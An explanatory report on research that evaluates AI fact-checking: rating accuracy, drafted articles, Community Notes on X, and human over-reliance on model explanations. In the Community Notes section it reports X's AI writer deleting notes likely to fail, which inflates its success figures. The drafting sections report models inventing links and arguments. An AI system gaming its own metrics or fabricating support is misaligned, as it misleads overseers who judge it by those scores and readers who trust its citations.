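Without retrieval, every model did badly. Llama 3.2 3B labelled roughly 70% of the claims Mostly False. Reasoning made little difference, and where it did raise the score, the average gain was 0.06.

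Part of the difficulty comes from the number of labels. DeVerna and colleagues cite earlier research in which GPT-3 was right about nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims when choosing only between true and false. On the six-point scale, its accuracy ranged from 10% for True claims to 47% for Mostly True ones.

Google's models almost never returned a link, which may be why web search did not help them. Almost 99% of the sources that OpenAI's models cited met NewsGuard's standard for credibility, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, but the sources leaned left, even with PolitiFact excluded. The researchers measured a site's leaning by whether Democrats or Republicans had shared it on Twitter, so the result describes a site's audience more than the accuracy of its articles. The lean would still matter to a fact-checker who has to defend a rating to readers of both parties.

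### Evidence that contains the answer

The curated summaries raised macro-F1 by an average of 233%, but they also gave the model the correct answer for nearly every claim. GPT-3.5 had written a summary of each PolitiFact article, and each entry in the database ended with PolitiFact's rating. The database included an entry for each claim the model had to rate, and for 98% of the claims, that entry was among the six retrieved.

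A simple program that found the matching summary and copied its last line would have been right about 98% of the time. The best model without web search, o1, was right 87% of the time. GPT-4o Search, the best overall, was right 92% of the time. GPT-4o Search recognised only 64% of the Pants on Fire claims and apparently rated most of the rest False.

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. The test with curated summaries can't establish this, because the summaries include the fact-checker's rating and conclusions, so a model could succeed without weighing any evidence. A better test would remove these from the summaries, or give the model only the documents the fact-checker had used. The web search results have a milder form of the same problem, because even without the curated summaries, OpenAI's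 search models linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim in 44% to 46% of their answers.

The curated condition shows that models are good at recognising a claim that someone has already checked. This is useful because the fact-checkers Hrckova and colleagues surveyed wanted help finding new versions of old falsehoods. The task doesn't require an expensive model, as GPT-4o mini did almost as well as o1. A person would still have to confirm that the new version is close enough to the old one, since a claim like "applications doubled" may be misleading one year and true the next.

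A new claim has no matching article. When the right summary was missing, models in the study often rated the claim anyway instead of choosing "Not enough information". In Full Fact's 2026 trial, some chatbots got claims right only after Full Fact's own articles had appeared. Staff recorded 39 major errors in the first five months of the trial.

### Claims less than a day old

A test on fresh claims gives a better idea of what a model can do before fact-checkers publish. *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) describes RealTiCheck, a system presented in November 2026. It searches the web for news about a claim, uses language models to judge the evidence, and combines the results into a yes-or-no verdict on whether the evidence supports the claim.

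On existing benchmarks, the system reached a macro-F1 of 0.81. This isn't comparable with the PolitiFact scores, because choosing between two outcomes is easier than choosing among six. Limiting the evidence to mainstream news raised macro-F1 by 5.9%, limiting it to relevant documents raised it by 14.7%, and applying both filters raised it by 19.1%. The gain from the relevance filter is consistent with Yao and colleagues' finding that irrelevant search results led to most of GPT-4o's wrong assessments.

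The news filter is harder to recommend to a fact-checker because, for the asylum claim, it could exclude the migration office's table and keep several articles that repeat the doubled total without the footnote.

The researchers then hired seven professional fact-checkers, who rated 174 claims over six days, each less than 24 hours old. RealTiCheck counts a claim as supported if the share of evidence supporting it reaches a set threshold. For example, if three of eight articles (37.5%) support a claim, it passes at a threshold of 25% but fails at 75%.

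Suppose a newsroom runs 100 claims through such a system, and its fact-checkers would rate 60 of them supported and 40 unsupported. The figures below are invented, but the 75% precision and 25% F1 match RealTiCheck's results.

| | 25% threshold | 75% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims that pass | 54 | 36 |
| Unsupported claims that pass (missed) | 16 | 5 |
| Supported claims held back (false alarms) | 6 | 24 |
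| Precision for "supported" | 77% | 88% |
| Recall for "supported" | 90% | 60% |
| F1 for "supported" | 0.83 | 0.71 |

Raising the threshold cuts the missed claims from 16 to 5, but increases the sound claims that fact-checkers have to review from 6 to 24. A newsroom that will publish whatever passes should accept the extra work, while one that only wants to decide what to check first may prefer the lower threshold. Arya and colleagues found that a majority vote among the pieces of evidence often did worse than a threshold chosen for the task.

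In the test, precision for supported claims was 0.88 at the 75% threshold, and F1 was 0.83 at the 25% threshold. How good that F1 is depends on how many claims the professionals found supported. If they had found 70% supported, a program that marked every claim as supported would have scored 0.82.

F1 rose to 0.87 on claims where the professionals were unanimous. Those were probably the easier claims, and a newsroom can't identify them until several people have rated them. The result is still stronger evidence of independent judgement than the curated PolitiFact scores, because the claims were so new that the web was much less likely to contain a finished fact-check. The test does not show whether the system can recognise accurate but misleading claims, because it has no label for them.

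### Languages and kinds of claim

PolitiFact mostly checks American politics in English, and models may do worse elsewhere. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and Mixtral 8x7B, all since replaced, on 61,514 claims in 30 languages. The models had to answer true, false or "no verdict" without searching the web. If fact-checkers had rated a claim "partly false" or "misleading", the only answer counted as correct was false.

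GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73% on the claims it rated, but it gave no verdict on 43% of the claims, so it correctly rated only about 42% of the whole set. The smaller Llama model rated far more claims and got about 57% of the set right, but it got roughly a third wrong, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. A fact-checker would probably prefer GPT-4o because it made fewer errors.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's error rate varied by language. It misjudged 50% of the Serbian claims it rated, 46% of the Arabic ones and 42% of the Polish ones, but only 17% of the German and 12.5% of the Dutch. With two possible answers, a 50% error rate is no better than random guessing. Some of this variation may arise because each country's fact-checkers choose different subjects and use their labels differently. The model also made more errors on claims about the economy and the environment (37%) than on claims about health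 (22%).

All five models did better on claims worded as opinions than on claims stated as facts, which are what fact-checkers mostly work on. GPT-4o scored 79% on the opinion-like claims and 65% on the factual ones. Saju and colleagues suspect that the models were responding to tone and plausibility instead of checking what they knew. Another possibility, which the study did not test, is that more of the opinion-like claims were false and the models tended to answer "false".

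GPT-4o also did better on claims made after its training data ended (80%) than on earlier ones (73%). This is consistent with the models judging claims by how they sound, although a recent claim can concern an old event, and developers sometimes add newer material. A model that judges claims this way will do worst on false claims that are soberly worded and include a plausible figure.

### Five models that disagree with one another

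The models of 2026 are much stronger, but a claim's rating still depends on which one a fact-checker uses. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, 2026) gave 1,000 claims to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro with search, and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, and compared their ratings with each other. The options were True, Mostly True, Misleading and False, and at least two of the five chose different labels on 67% of the claims. The data date from 21 May 2026.

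Jordanov works for Lenz, which runs the fact-checking platform where users submitted the claims. Lenz benefits if people conclude that they can't rely on a single chatbot, but it published every claim and label and left its own ratings out of the comparison.

The 67% includes claims on which only one of the five models dissented, so it overstates how often any two models disagreed. On average, two models chose the same label 60% of the time. But on 34% of the claims, at least two models were two or more steps apart, and on 21%, one model answered True and another False.

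Jordanov also reports Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The version used here counts a disagreement between True and False as worse than one between True and Mostly True. The five models scored 0.639, so their disagreement was about 36% of what chance would have produced. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended relying on data only when alpha is above 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.80.

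The models rarely all agreed on a middle label. Of the 328 claims on which they were unanimous, they rated four Misleading and none Mostly True. Gemini 3 Pro labelled 94% of all the claims True or False, while Claude Opus 4.7 gave 45% of them a middle label. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from how the models use the scale, and would remain even if they agreed on the facts.

The models would probably perform better in a newsroom than they did under these conditions. Each had to answer with a single label and no explanation. Three of the five could not search the web, although all the claims had been submitted since mid-February 2026 and some would have concerned recent events.

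A second edition of Lenz's *Beyond Benchmarks*, with data from July 2026, removed these handicaps. It used new claims, five labels with definitions, and five newer models that could all reason and search: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sonar Deep Research and Grok 4.5. When Claude Fable 5 failed to answer, Claude Opus 4.8 replaced it. The models still disagreed on 63% of the claims, but alpha rose to 0.77 and only 3% of the claims received both True and False ratings. Lenz warns against comparing the two editions' rates because the scales differ, but search probably removed many of the starkest conflicts.

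The models also rated their own confidence from 1 to 10, and 76% of the scores were 9 or 10, so a high score from one model isn't very informative. All five models gave at least 9 for 451 of the 997 usable claims, and their ratings of those claims were two or more labels apart only 3% of the time. A newsroom could use several models this way to find claims that need a closer look. But nobody had rated the claims by hand, so we can't tell from this test how often all five agreed on the wrong answer. Models that learned from similar text and read the same web pages may well make the same mistakes.

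### When professionals disagree

All the comparisons with fact-checkers treat the professional's rating as the right answer, but professionals sometimes disagree with each other. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023) compared ratings from Snopes and PolitiFact. Of 749 claims that both checked, 228 received different ratings, but only one conflict remained after the researchers adjusted for minor differences between the scales. Poynter (2023) describes a claim about deporting "anyone" involved in voter fraud. Snopes took "anyone" to mean illegal immigrants and rated the claim Mostly True, while PolitiFact took it to include any American and rated the claim Mostly False.

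Agreement looks lower when fact-checkers rate social media posts. An early version of *@Grok Is This True?* compared ratings of 100 posts on X from 2025. Human fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time. The Grok bot agreed with them 54.5% of the time and the Perplexity bot 57.7%. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) cite later figures from the same research, based on 188 posts. Agreement was 57.9% for Grok-3 and 59.3% among three hired professionals.

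By that measure, Grok-3 matched a professional almost as often as another professional would. But the percentages don't show what the disagreements were about. Two fact-checkers may accept the same evidence and differ over how misleading an omission is, which an editor can settle by discussing it with them. A model may disagree because it relied on an outdated page, in which case its rating needs to be corrected.

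Snopes and PolitiFact gave the same rating to about 70% of the claims they had both checked, so a model that matched PolitiFact 70% of the time might be doing about as well as another professional. GPT-4o matched it 27% of the time from memory, which is far too low to be explained by disagreement among fact-checkers. With curated summaries, the best models matched it 87% to 92% of the time. That would be surprisingly high for an independent rater, and is easier to explain if the models were copying from the summaries.

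The choice of claims also affects the comparison. Only a quarter of the claims in DeVerna and colleagues' sample were True or Mostly True, because fact-checkers tend to pick claims they suspect. Wack and Warren looked at posts that X users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Where Grok gave a clear answer, it called 51.4% of the posts true. A model inclined to answer "false" would therefore do better on PolitiFact's archive than on questions from the public. Only 30% of Grok's answers named or linked to a source, so a fact-checker would have had to check most of the posts from scratch.

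In *NewsBench* (October 2026), a test of AI news reporting, expert evaluators judging whether claims were true had an alpha of only 0.39, compared with 0.639 among Jordanov's models, although the claims and labels differed. Most of the experts' disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard. For example, they could reasonably differ over whether the evidence justified "most states" in a claim about how many governments openly question the UN Security Council's legitimacy.

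Senior fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 claims that the experts had marked true and an AI judge had flagged as false. In 60% of these cases, the AI judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. For example, the experts had marked as true a claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. A test that took the experts' label as final would have counted the AI judge's answer as an error.

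## Drafting the published fact-check

Fact-checkers who have agreed on a rating still have to explain it. Readers of the asylum fact-check who see only "Half True" and two links won't learn why a footnote about renewals matters. In *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?*, Sahnan, Corney and colleagues (2025) asked professionals what a good article contains, built a system called QRAFT to write one, and had fact-checkers score the results. Some of the researchers work for fact-checking organisations, including Full Fact and Pagella Politica.

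### What the article has to contain

The four fact-checkers interviewed wanted an article to explain the claim's origin and context. They wanted it to cover each way the audience could reasonably have understood the claim, then argue from the evidence to the rating, using sources readers can open for themselves. Some organisations also require an explanation of why the claim was worth checking.

For the asylum claim, the argument might run: "The migration office received 16,000 applications this year and 8,000 last year. Since July, its count has included renewals, which it used to count separately. The figures therefore do not show that twice as many people applied for the first time." The first two sentences report the evidence, and the third connects it to what listeners probably understood. Without the third sentence, readers would have to work out the reason for the rating themselves.

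The interviewees expected models to have trouble with that third sentence. One predicted that a model would "just give a summary of the evidence" instead of arguing from it. Another had seen models make up arguments and web addresses to fit a rating.

### Planner, writer and editor

QRAFT neither searches for evidence nor rates the claim. A person supplies the claim, its rating and the evidence documents, and three AI agents then write the article:

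1. The planner goes through each document and lists the points that bear on the claim and its rating.
2. The planner proposes an outline, following guidelines that the researchers based on the interviews.
3. The writer turns the outline and the list of points into a draft.
4. The planner compares the draft with the guidelines. It can revise the outline and have the writer start again, up to five times.
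5. The editor asks the writer ten questions about unclear passages, one after another, and the writer answers them.
6. The editor lists edits and the writer makes them. The last two steps repeat until the editor has no more changes or has completed five rounds.

The planner and writer ran on GPT-4o mini and the editor on GPT-4o, both since replaced. An article cost about six cents on average.

The first step is a weak point because the writer works from the planner's list, not the documents. If the planner leaves out the footnote about renewals, the writer cannot explain it. The planner also has the rating when it chooses the points, so it may favour points that fit it. Sahnan and colleagues acknowledge that the lists may lose context but did not measure how often this happened.

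### Invented links and unused sources

The researchers ran QRAFT on 1,227 claims that professionals had already checked. They compared it with a plain prompt to GPT-4o mini and with Storm, a system for writing Wikipedia-style articles that they adapted to the task. They counted a link as invented if it was not among the evidence documents. In QRAFT's articles, 1.29% of the links were invented, compared with 1.63% for Storm and 2.30% for the plain prompt. Without the editor, QRAFT's figure was 3.51%.

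The gap was wider on 240 harder claims from Snopes, none of which was simply true or false. There, 3.93% of the links in the plain prompt's output were invented, compared with 1.46% in QRAFT's.

QRAFT also cited more than 90% of the sources it received, while the plain prompt cited about 30%. An editor might therefore have more invented links to remove from QRAFT's drafts, despite its lower error rate. If each claim had ten sources, QRAFT would cite about nine and the plain prompt about three. At the measured error rates, 100 such articles would contain about 12 invented links with QRAFT and 7 with the plain prompt.

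Software can find these links by checking every link in a draft against the list of supplied documents. Neither the invented-link rate nor the share of sources cited measures whether a genuine link supports the sentence beside it. A separate automatic check compared the drafts' statements with the professionals' articles, which backed 83% of QRAFT's statements and 74% of those from the plain prompt. Some of the rest may have been true details that the professionals left out.

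### What fact-checkers thought of the drafts

For the expert test, the researchers chose 12 climate claims that various organisations had checked. For each claim, the experts scored four articles from 1 to 5 without knowing which one a person had written.

| Article | Publishability | Evidence presentation | Comprehensibility | Explains why the claim matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers' own | 4.83 | 4.79 | 4.66 | 3.25 |
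| QRAFT | 3.25 | 3.45 | 4.16 | 3.75 |
| Plain prompt | 3.16 | 3.62 | 3.91 | 2.83 |
| Storm | 2.00 | 3.29 | 3.50 | 3.41 |

The human articles were clearly the most publishable. QRAFT scored only slightly higher than the plain prompt, 3.25 to 3.16. If one expert scored each article, as the averages suggest, that is a difference of one point on one article. Most experts ranked QRAFT's article second, but the test gives little reason to think that three agents and several rounds of editing produce a much more publishable draft than one prompt. The experts would rather have written an article from scratch than used Storm's.

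QRAFT scored higher than the professionals on explaining why a claim mattered. This result is less impressive because some organisations do not expect their writers to include that explanation.

The researchers also had a model, Prometheus 2, score evidence presentation. It gave QRAFT 4.56, while the experts gave it 3.45. The model scored articles from the large automatic test and the experts scored only the 12 on climate, so the gap does not measure exactly how much higher the model scores the same work. But the two also ranked the systems differently. The model scored QRAFT well above the plain prompt, which got 4.11, while the experts scored QRAFT slightly below it. A newsroom choosing a drafting tool should therefore have its own staff read some drafts before relying on a model's scores.

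### A correct figure without an argument

One of QRAFT's articles dealt with a claim that the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is natural. It gave the amount of carbon dioxide people emit by burning fossil fuels but didn't explain how that figure related to the claim. Someone who believed the claim could accept the figure and reply that oceans, soils and forests emit far more.

The missing step is that land and oceans also absorb carbon dioxide, as much as natural sources release plus part of what people emit. The rest of what people emit accumulates in the air, so people are responsible for a significant share of the carbon dioxide there now. With that explanation, the emissions figure becomes evidence against the claim.

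An automatic support checker would pass the sentence about emissions, and more citations would not help, because the fault is in the article's reasoning. An editor has to read the whole argument to notice it.

The experts also complained that the drafts included details that did not help explain the rating, and that they repeated a point for each source that made it, where a professional would make it once and cite all the sources together. Some drafts also overgeneralised, leaving out the context in which a statement was true.

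The experts said a complete draft from QRAFT would not save them much time, because they would have to check it more closely than a colleague's work. This is their professional impression, since nobody timed them. They also said the draft gave them ideas for structuring their own articles. They saw more promise in a tool they could direct at every stage. With the asylum claim, for example, a fact-checker could add the footnote to the planner's list before the writer began.

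### Drafts from newer models

In 2026, CheckThat!, an annual competition for fact-checking software, added an article-writing task. Each system receives a claim, its rating and the evidence, and has to write a full article with citations (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026, *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*). The test set had 1,158 claims. As a baseline, the organisers gave GPT-5 mini a plain prompt and up to 4,000 characters from each source.

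Two of the competing teams used older, openly available models. Truong and Tian (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, used Llama 3.1 8B and came third of nine teams. Hasan, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026*, used Qwen2.5 32B to plan, write and revise each article, and a smaller model to check its citations.

Software scored the articles from 0 to 1 on four measures:

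- agreement with the article that professionals had published
- citation recall, the share of cited sentences that the cited pages back
- citation precision, which also requires that every page cited for the sentence is needed
- sources cited, the share of the supplied sources that appear as citations, whether or not they back anything

| Measure | GPT-5 mini, plain prompt | Truong and Tian | Hasan and colleagues |
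|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with professionals | 0.298 | 0.295 | 0.245 |
| Citation recall | 0.240 | 0.276 | 0.339 |
| Citation precision | 0.223 | 0.240 | 0.337 |
| Sources cited | 0.329 | 0.902 | 0.394 |
| Average | 0.272 | 0.428 | 0.329 |

Truong and Tian's high average comes almost entirely from the number of sources cited, and part of that number is padding. Their program ended articles with a list of sources that it had "consulted but could not be accessed". The list included documents whose opening text did not resemble the claim closely enough, so it could include pages that had opened normally. Truong and Tian say they added the list to raise the score, but a fact-checker could not publish such a statement. Without the sources-cited measure, the averages would be 0.25 for the baseline, 0.27 for Truong and Tian, and 0.31 for Hasan and colleagues.

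Checking citations helped, but even in articles written by Hasan and colleagues' system, the cited pages fully supported only about a third of the sentences with citations. The true share is probably higher, because scoring software can miss indirect support.

Neither team's articles agreed more closely with the professionals' than the baseline's did. Length may explain part of this. Hasan and colleagues limited their articles to 450 words, while the professionals' averaged 2,105, so they had to omit much of what the professionals included. In a trial on 200 claims, telling the model the rating raised Truong and Tian's agreement score only from 0.298 to 0.311, although it made the citations much better.

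Hasan and colleagues instruct the planner to record any conflict between the evidence and the rating it receives, and the writer to explain that conflict to readers. A newsroom could copy this as a sensible precaution against the made-up arguments that one of QRAFT's interviewees had seen, though Hasan's team did not test its effect separately.

The competition provides little evidence about the best models of late 2026, because none of these three systems used one. Nobody appears to have repeated the blind expert test with such models, which may be much better at connecting evidence to a rating.

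### Community Notes as drafts

On the social network X, AI systems already draft short fact-checks for the public, and a crowd decides which ones appear. A Community Note is a short comment with sources that X displays beneath a misleading post. AI writers have been able to propose notes since September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, who work on the programme at X's parent company, describe the process:

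1. Users request a note on a post or ask X's chatbot, Grok, whether it is true. X passes posts with enough of these signals to the AI writers.
2. An AI writer researches the post and proposes a note, which X labels as AI-generated. Human contributors can write a note on any post at any time.
3. Contributors vote on whether the note is helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.
4. An algorithm marks the note Helpful if people who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful. X then shows it to everyone. Other notes become Not Helpful or wait for more votes.

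A contributor can vote without opening the sources, so this is looser than the vetting a newsroom would do.

Outside developers can run AI writers too. A new one has to produce 50 trial notes, and at least 95% of them must have working links. After that, X sets its daily limit according to its hit rate:

hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) ÷ all notes

For example, a writer with 14 Helpful and 4 Not Helpful notes out of 100 has a hit rate of 10%, so it can submit 50 notes a day. At 20%, it can submit 500. The formula rewards notes that voters like, and X does not separately check whether the notes are accurate.

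In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible Community Notes on X, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* (2026). In June, X's own AI writer, which uses Grok 4.20 and a customised version of Grok, wrote 41% of the notes proposed and 52% of the notes marked Helpful.

### How often voters approve AI-written notes

Three analyses compare how often AI and human notes reach the public. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers every note over seven months. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer, which used Grok 4 Fast for research and GPT-5 mini for writing, and compared its notes with human notes on the same set of posts. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers a later period.

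| Analysis | Period | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker | November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| De and colleagues | February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |

AI notes did better overall in R Street's figures, but human notes did better in Li and Bakker's comparison. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of posts. AI writers work on posts that users have already flagged, which attract more votes, while people also write notes on obscure posts and cryptocurrency scams that few contributors see. X showed human notes on the flagged posts in Li and Bakker's study about twice as often as human notes in general. R Street's figures therefore exaggerate the difference in quality.

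Li and Bakker's figures have the opposite problem. Where a post had both kinds of note, people had usually written theirs first, and the human notes had a median of 51 votes, compared with 22 for the AI notes. The algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few votes. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had voted on every note under a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18. Most people who voted on both an AI note and a human note gave them the same vote. The rest had a small but real preference for the AI note, favoring it 54% of the time.

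R Street also looked only at notes that had received a final verdict, and found that 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human notes were Helpful. Deleting notes can inflate such a percentage, because a deleted note may never receive the Not Helpful verdict that would have counted against its writer. By June 2026, X's own AI writer was checking the votes on its notes every minute and deleting notes that seemed likely to fail, sometimes after only three votes.

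Most notes of either kind never reach the public. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites earlier research which found that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never had one displayed. The notes that did appear typically came after about 80% of the reading and sharing had happened. AI writers can help produce notes faster and in greater numbers. In June 2026, 42% of the posts with a Helpful note had no note from a human contributor, while 30% had no AI note.

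### Helpful and accurate

A note marked Helpful can still be wrong. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) tested health notes with an AI checker, which judged 14.0% of those marked Helpful to be incorrect. The researchers examined 89 such notes and found claims that the sources did not support, distorted accounts of the sources, and overgeneralisation. Some of the disagreements may have been the checker's mistakes. By contrast, Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate.

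Both results mainly concern notes people wrote before AI writers arrived. Professionals do not appear to have checked a large sample of AI-written notes. The closest evidence comes from the reasons voters gave in Li and Bakker's study. When voters were not fully satisfied with a note, they called it incorrect about equally often whether AI (24%) or a person (23%) had written it. They called AI notes unnecessary more often than human notes (37% against 26%), frequently because the AI writer had taken a joke or an opinion literally. Voters who found a note at least somewhat helpful praised its sources more often when AI had written it (58% against 51%).

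These votes measure what readers noticed. They would not reflect an error that only a specialist would spot, or the omission of a condition stated in a source that nobody opened.

Voters do stop some bad drafts. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes an AI-written note on a September 2025 incident that voters kept off the post. The AI appeared to lack the information that Donald Trump was serving a second term.

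Another error spread before voters had dealt with it. In October 2025, an AI writer proposed a note falsely saying that a new MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston dated from 2017. X never approved the note, but contributors could see the draft, screenshots of it circulated, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it that he later deleted. Many of the fact-checkers whom Bozkurt and colleagues interviewed said that AI should not publish notes without human oversight. People did control publication in this case, but the draft was already partly public because thousands of contributors could read it. A newsroom avoids this risk by keeping its drafts internal.

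### Letting people revise the draft

In February 2026, X introduced a version of the system closer to what QRAFT's experts had wanted. Grok drafts a Collaborative Note, contributors vote on it and suggest changes, and Grok selects which suggestions to use in the next version. De and colleagues analysed all 19,146 note versions produced by early May, on 10,600 posts.

The suggestions improved the notes. Both the final and best versions scored significantly higher than the first draft, although many notes got worse at some point during revision. Grok adopted 38% of the suggestions that criticised a source, but only 1% of those that expressed a moral or personal opinion. Notes improved most after suggestions that challenged the main claim, commented on whether the post needed a note, or corrected the wording.

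Even so, only 1.8% of Collaborative Notes became Helpful, far below the rates for notes that people or AI systems wrote alone. If that figure counts each version separately, at most about 3% of the posts received a Helpful Collaborative Note. The posts may have been harder, since three-quarters of them had no other kind of note. A shortage of voters also held the notes back. Half of them had five or fewer voters across all versions, and only 41% of the people who voted on a first draft came back to vote on the second.

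## How a model's explanation changes the judgement of the person checking it

A fact-checker who asks a model to rate a claim usually gets an explanation along with the rating. The professionals Warren and colleagues interviewed in 2024 wanted one, because a score alone gave them nothing to check. In several experiments, however, people who read a model's explanation accepted more wrong answers than people who read the source, even though an explanation should in principle make a wrong rating easier to catch by letting the checker look for the faulty step in its argument.

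Over-reliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, including when the person would have judged correctly alone. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring output that is right. To measure both, researchers ask people to answer a question alone, show them the model's answer, and let them change their minds. They then calculate two shares:

- relative AI reliance = cases in which the person switched to the right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the model was right
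- relative self-reliance = cases in which the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was right at first and the model was wrong

Schemmer and colleagues defined the measures of AI reliance and self-reliance in 2023, according to *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024). A good checker would score high on both. Someone who always follows the model scores 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse.

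Suppose a checker rates 100 claims, first alone and then with a model's help. On 20 claims the checker is wrong and the model is right, and the checker switches to the right rating on 15 of them (75%). On another 10 the checker is right and the model is wrong, and the checker keeps the right rating on only four (40%). The model's help produces a net gain of nine correct ratings (15 − 6), but it also introduces six errors that the checker did not make alone.

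Most of the experiments described here did not record people's answers before they saw the model's output, so they can show only how often people accepted wrong output. None of the experiments tested professional fact-checkers. Most participants were paid members of the public, and one experiment tested doctors.

### Explanations against passages

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) were the first to compare ChatGPT's explanations with retrieved passages as an aid to checking claims, in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They paid 80 crowdworkers, in five groups of 16, to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. Each group received a different kind of help. The claims came from a collection whose writers had used Wikipedia facts to try to fool readers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, since replaced, wrote the explanations from ten Wikipedia paragraphs, and its verdicts were right for 78%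 of the claims.

The table shows people's accuracy separately for the claims that ChatGPT's ordinary explanation got right and those it got wrong. It sorts the claims this way for every group, including the people who never saw that explanation.

| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
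| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people judged claims about as accurately with ChatGPT's explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help.

A more accurate model would make the averages look even better. If people's accuracy in each column stayed the same, explanations would beat passages overall whenever the model was right more than about 70% of the time. At 95%, people would average 84% with explanations and 78% with passages, but those given explanations would still miss 65% of the model's errors. This assumes that people would treat a better model's explanations the same way, but they might trust it more, and its remaining errors might be harder to spot.

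People spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the subject. Those who rejected a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT rejected the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said he died in a Massachusetts town and was buried in a Bronx cemetery. A stronger model may not make such obvious mistakes.

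When people saw the passages as well as the explanation, their accuracy on the claims ChatGPT got wrong was 43%, not significantly better than with the explanation alone. They also took slightly longer than with the passages alone.

### Arguments for both sides

Si and colleagues also had ChatGPT argue for and against each claim, and showed the two arguments side by side. This raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims that the ordinary explanation got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on those it got right. In both cases, people did no better than they did with passages.

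Most often, people checking the claims chose whichever argument seemed more convincing, which is risky when a model can argue fluently for a falsehood. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. ChatGPT's supporting argument gave his ranking on Wikipedia as third, while its opposing argument gave it as fifth, and people could tell which was right only by checking the passage.

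A newer experiment gives the idea some further support. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 high-school graduates to judge DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Half of the answers were wrong, and they chose problems the participants were unlikely to solve themselves.

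| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| R1's written reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Only the two-sided explanation clearly improved both figures. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily produce a gap of seven or even eleven points. Participants' ratings were a poor guide to what helped them. They rated the one-sided argument helpful most often (83% of the time), although those who read it accepted the most wrong answers.

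The opposing argument is probably most useful to a fact-checker as a list of claims to look up. If one claim is that the migration office now counts renewals, the checker can open the table and see whether it does.

### The CSIRO experiment

In March 2026, Irons, Cooper and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reported an experiment closer to checking answers about a document. They recruited 162 people in the United States through a website for paid research participants. Each person checked 15 answers, five on each of three articles about threatened animals. The five answers gave the study's location, the technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

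GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, extracted the answers. They were all correct, so the researchers had the model write plausible wrong answers and mixed them in until about 30% of the answers were wrong. One group of 54 people could read the full article. A second group saw the three paragraphs that best matched the wording of the answer, and a third saw only an explanation by the same model.

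| Measure | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The last two rows are calculations from the group averages and do not appear in the paper. A person is accurate when accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, so if exactly 30% of the answers are wrong:

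share of wrong answers accepted = (acceptance − accuracy + 30%) ÷ 60%

For the explanation group this is (86.5 − 80.8 + 30) ÷ 60, or about 60%. Irons and colleagues' chart of accuracy on the wrong answers fits this calculation. The explanation group did much worse than the others, about 1.2 standard deviations below the full-article group and 1.8 below the passage group.

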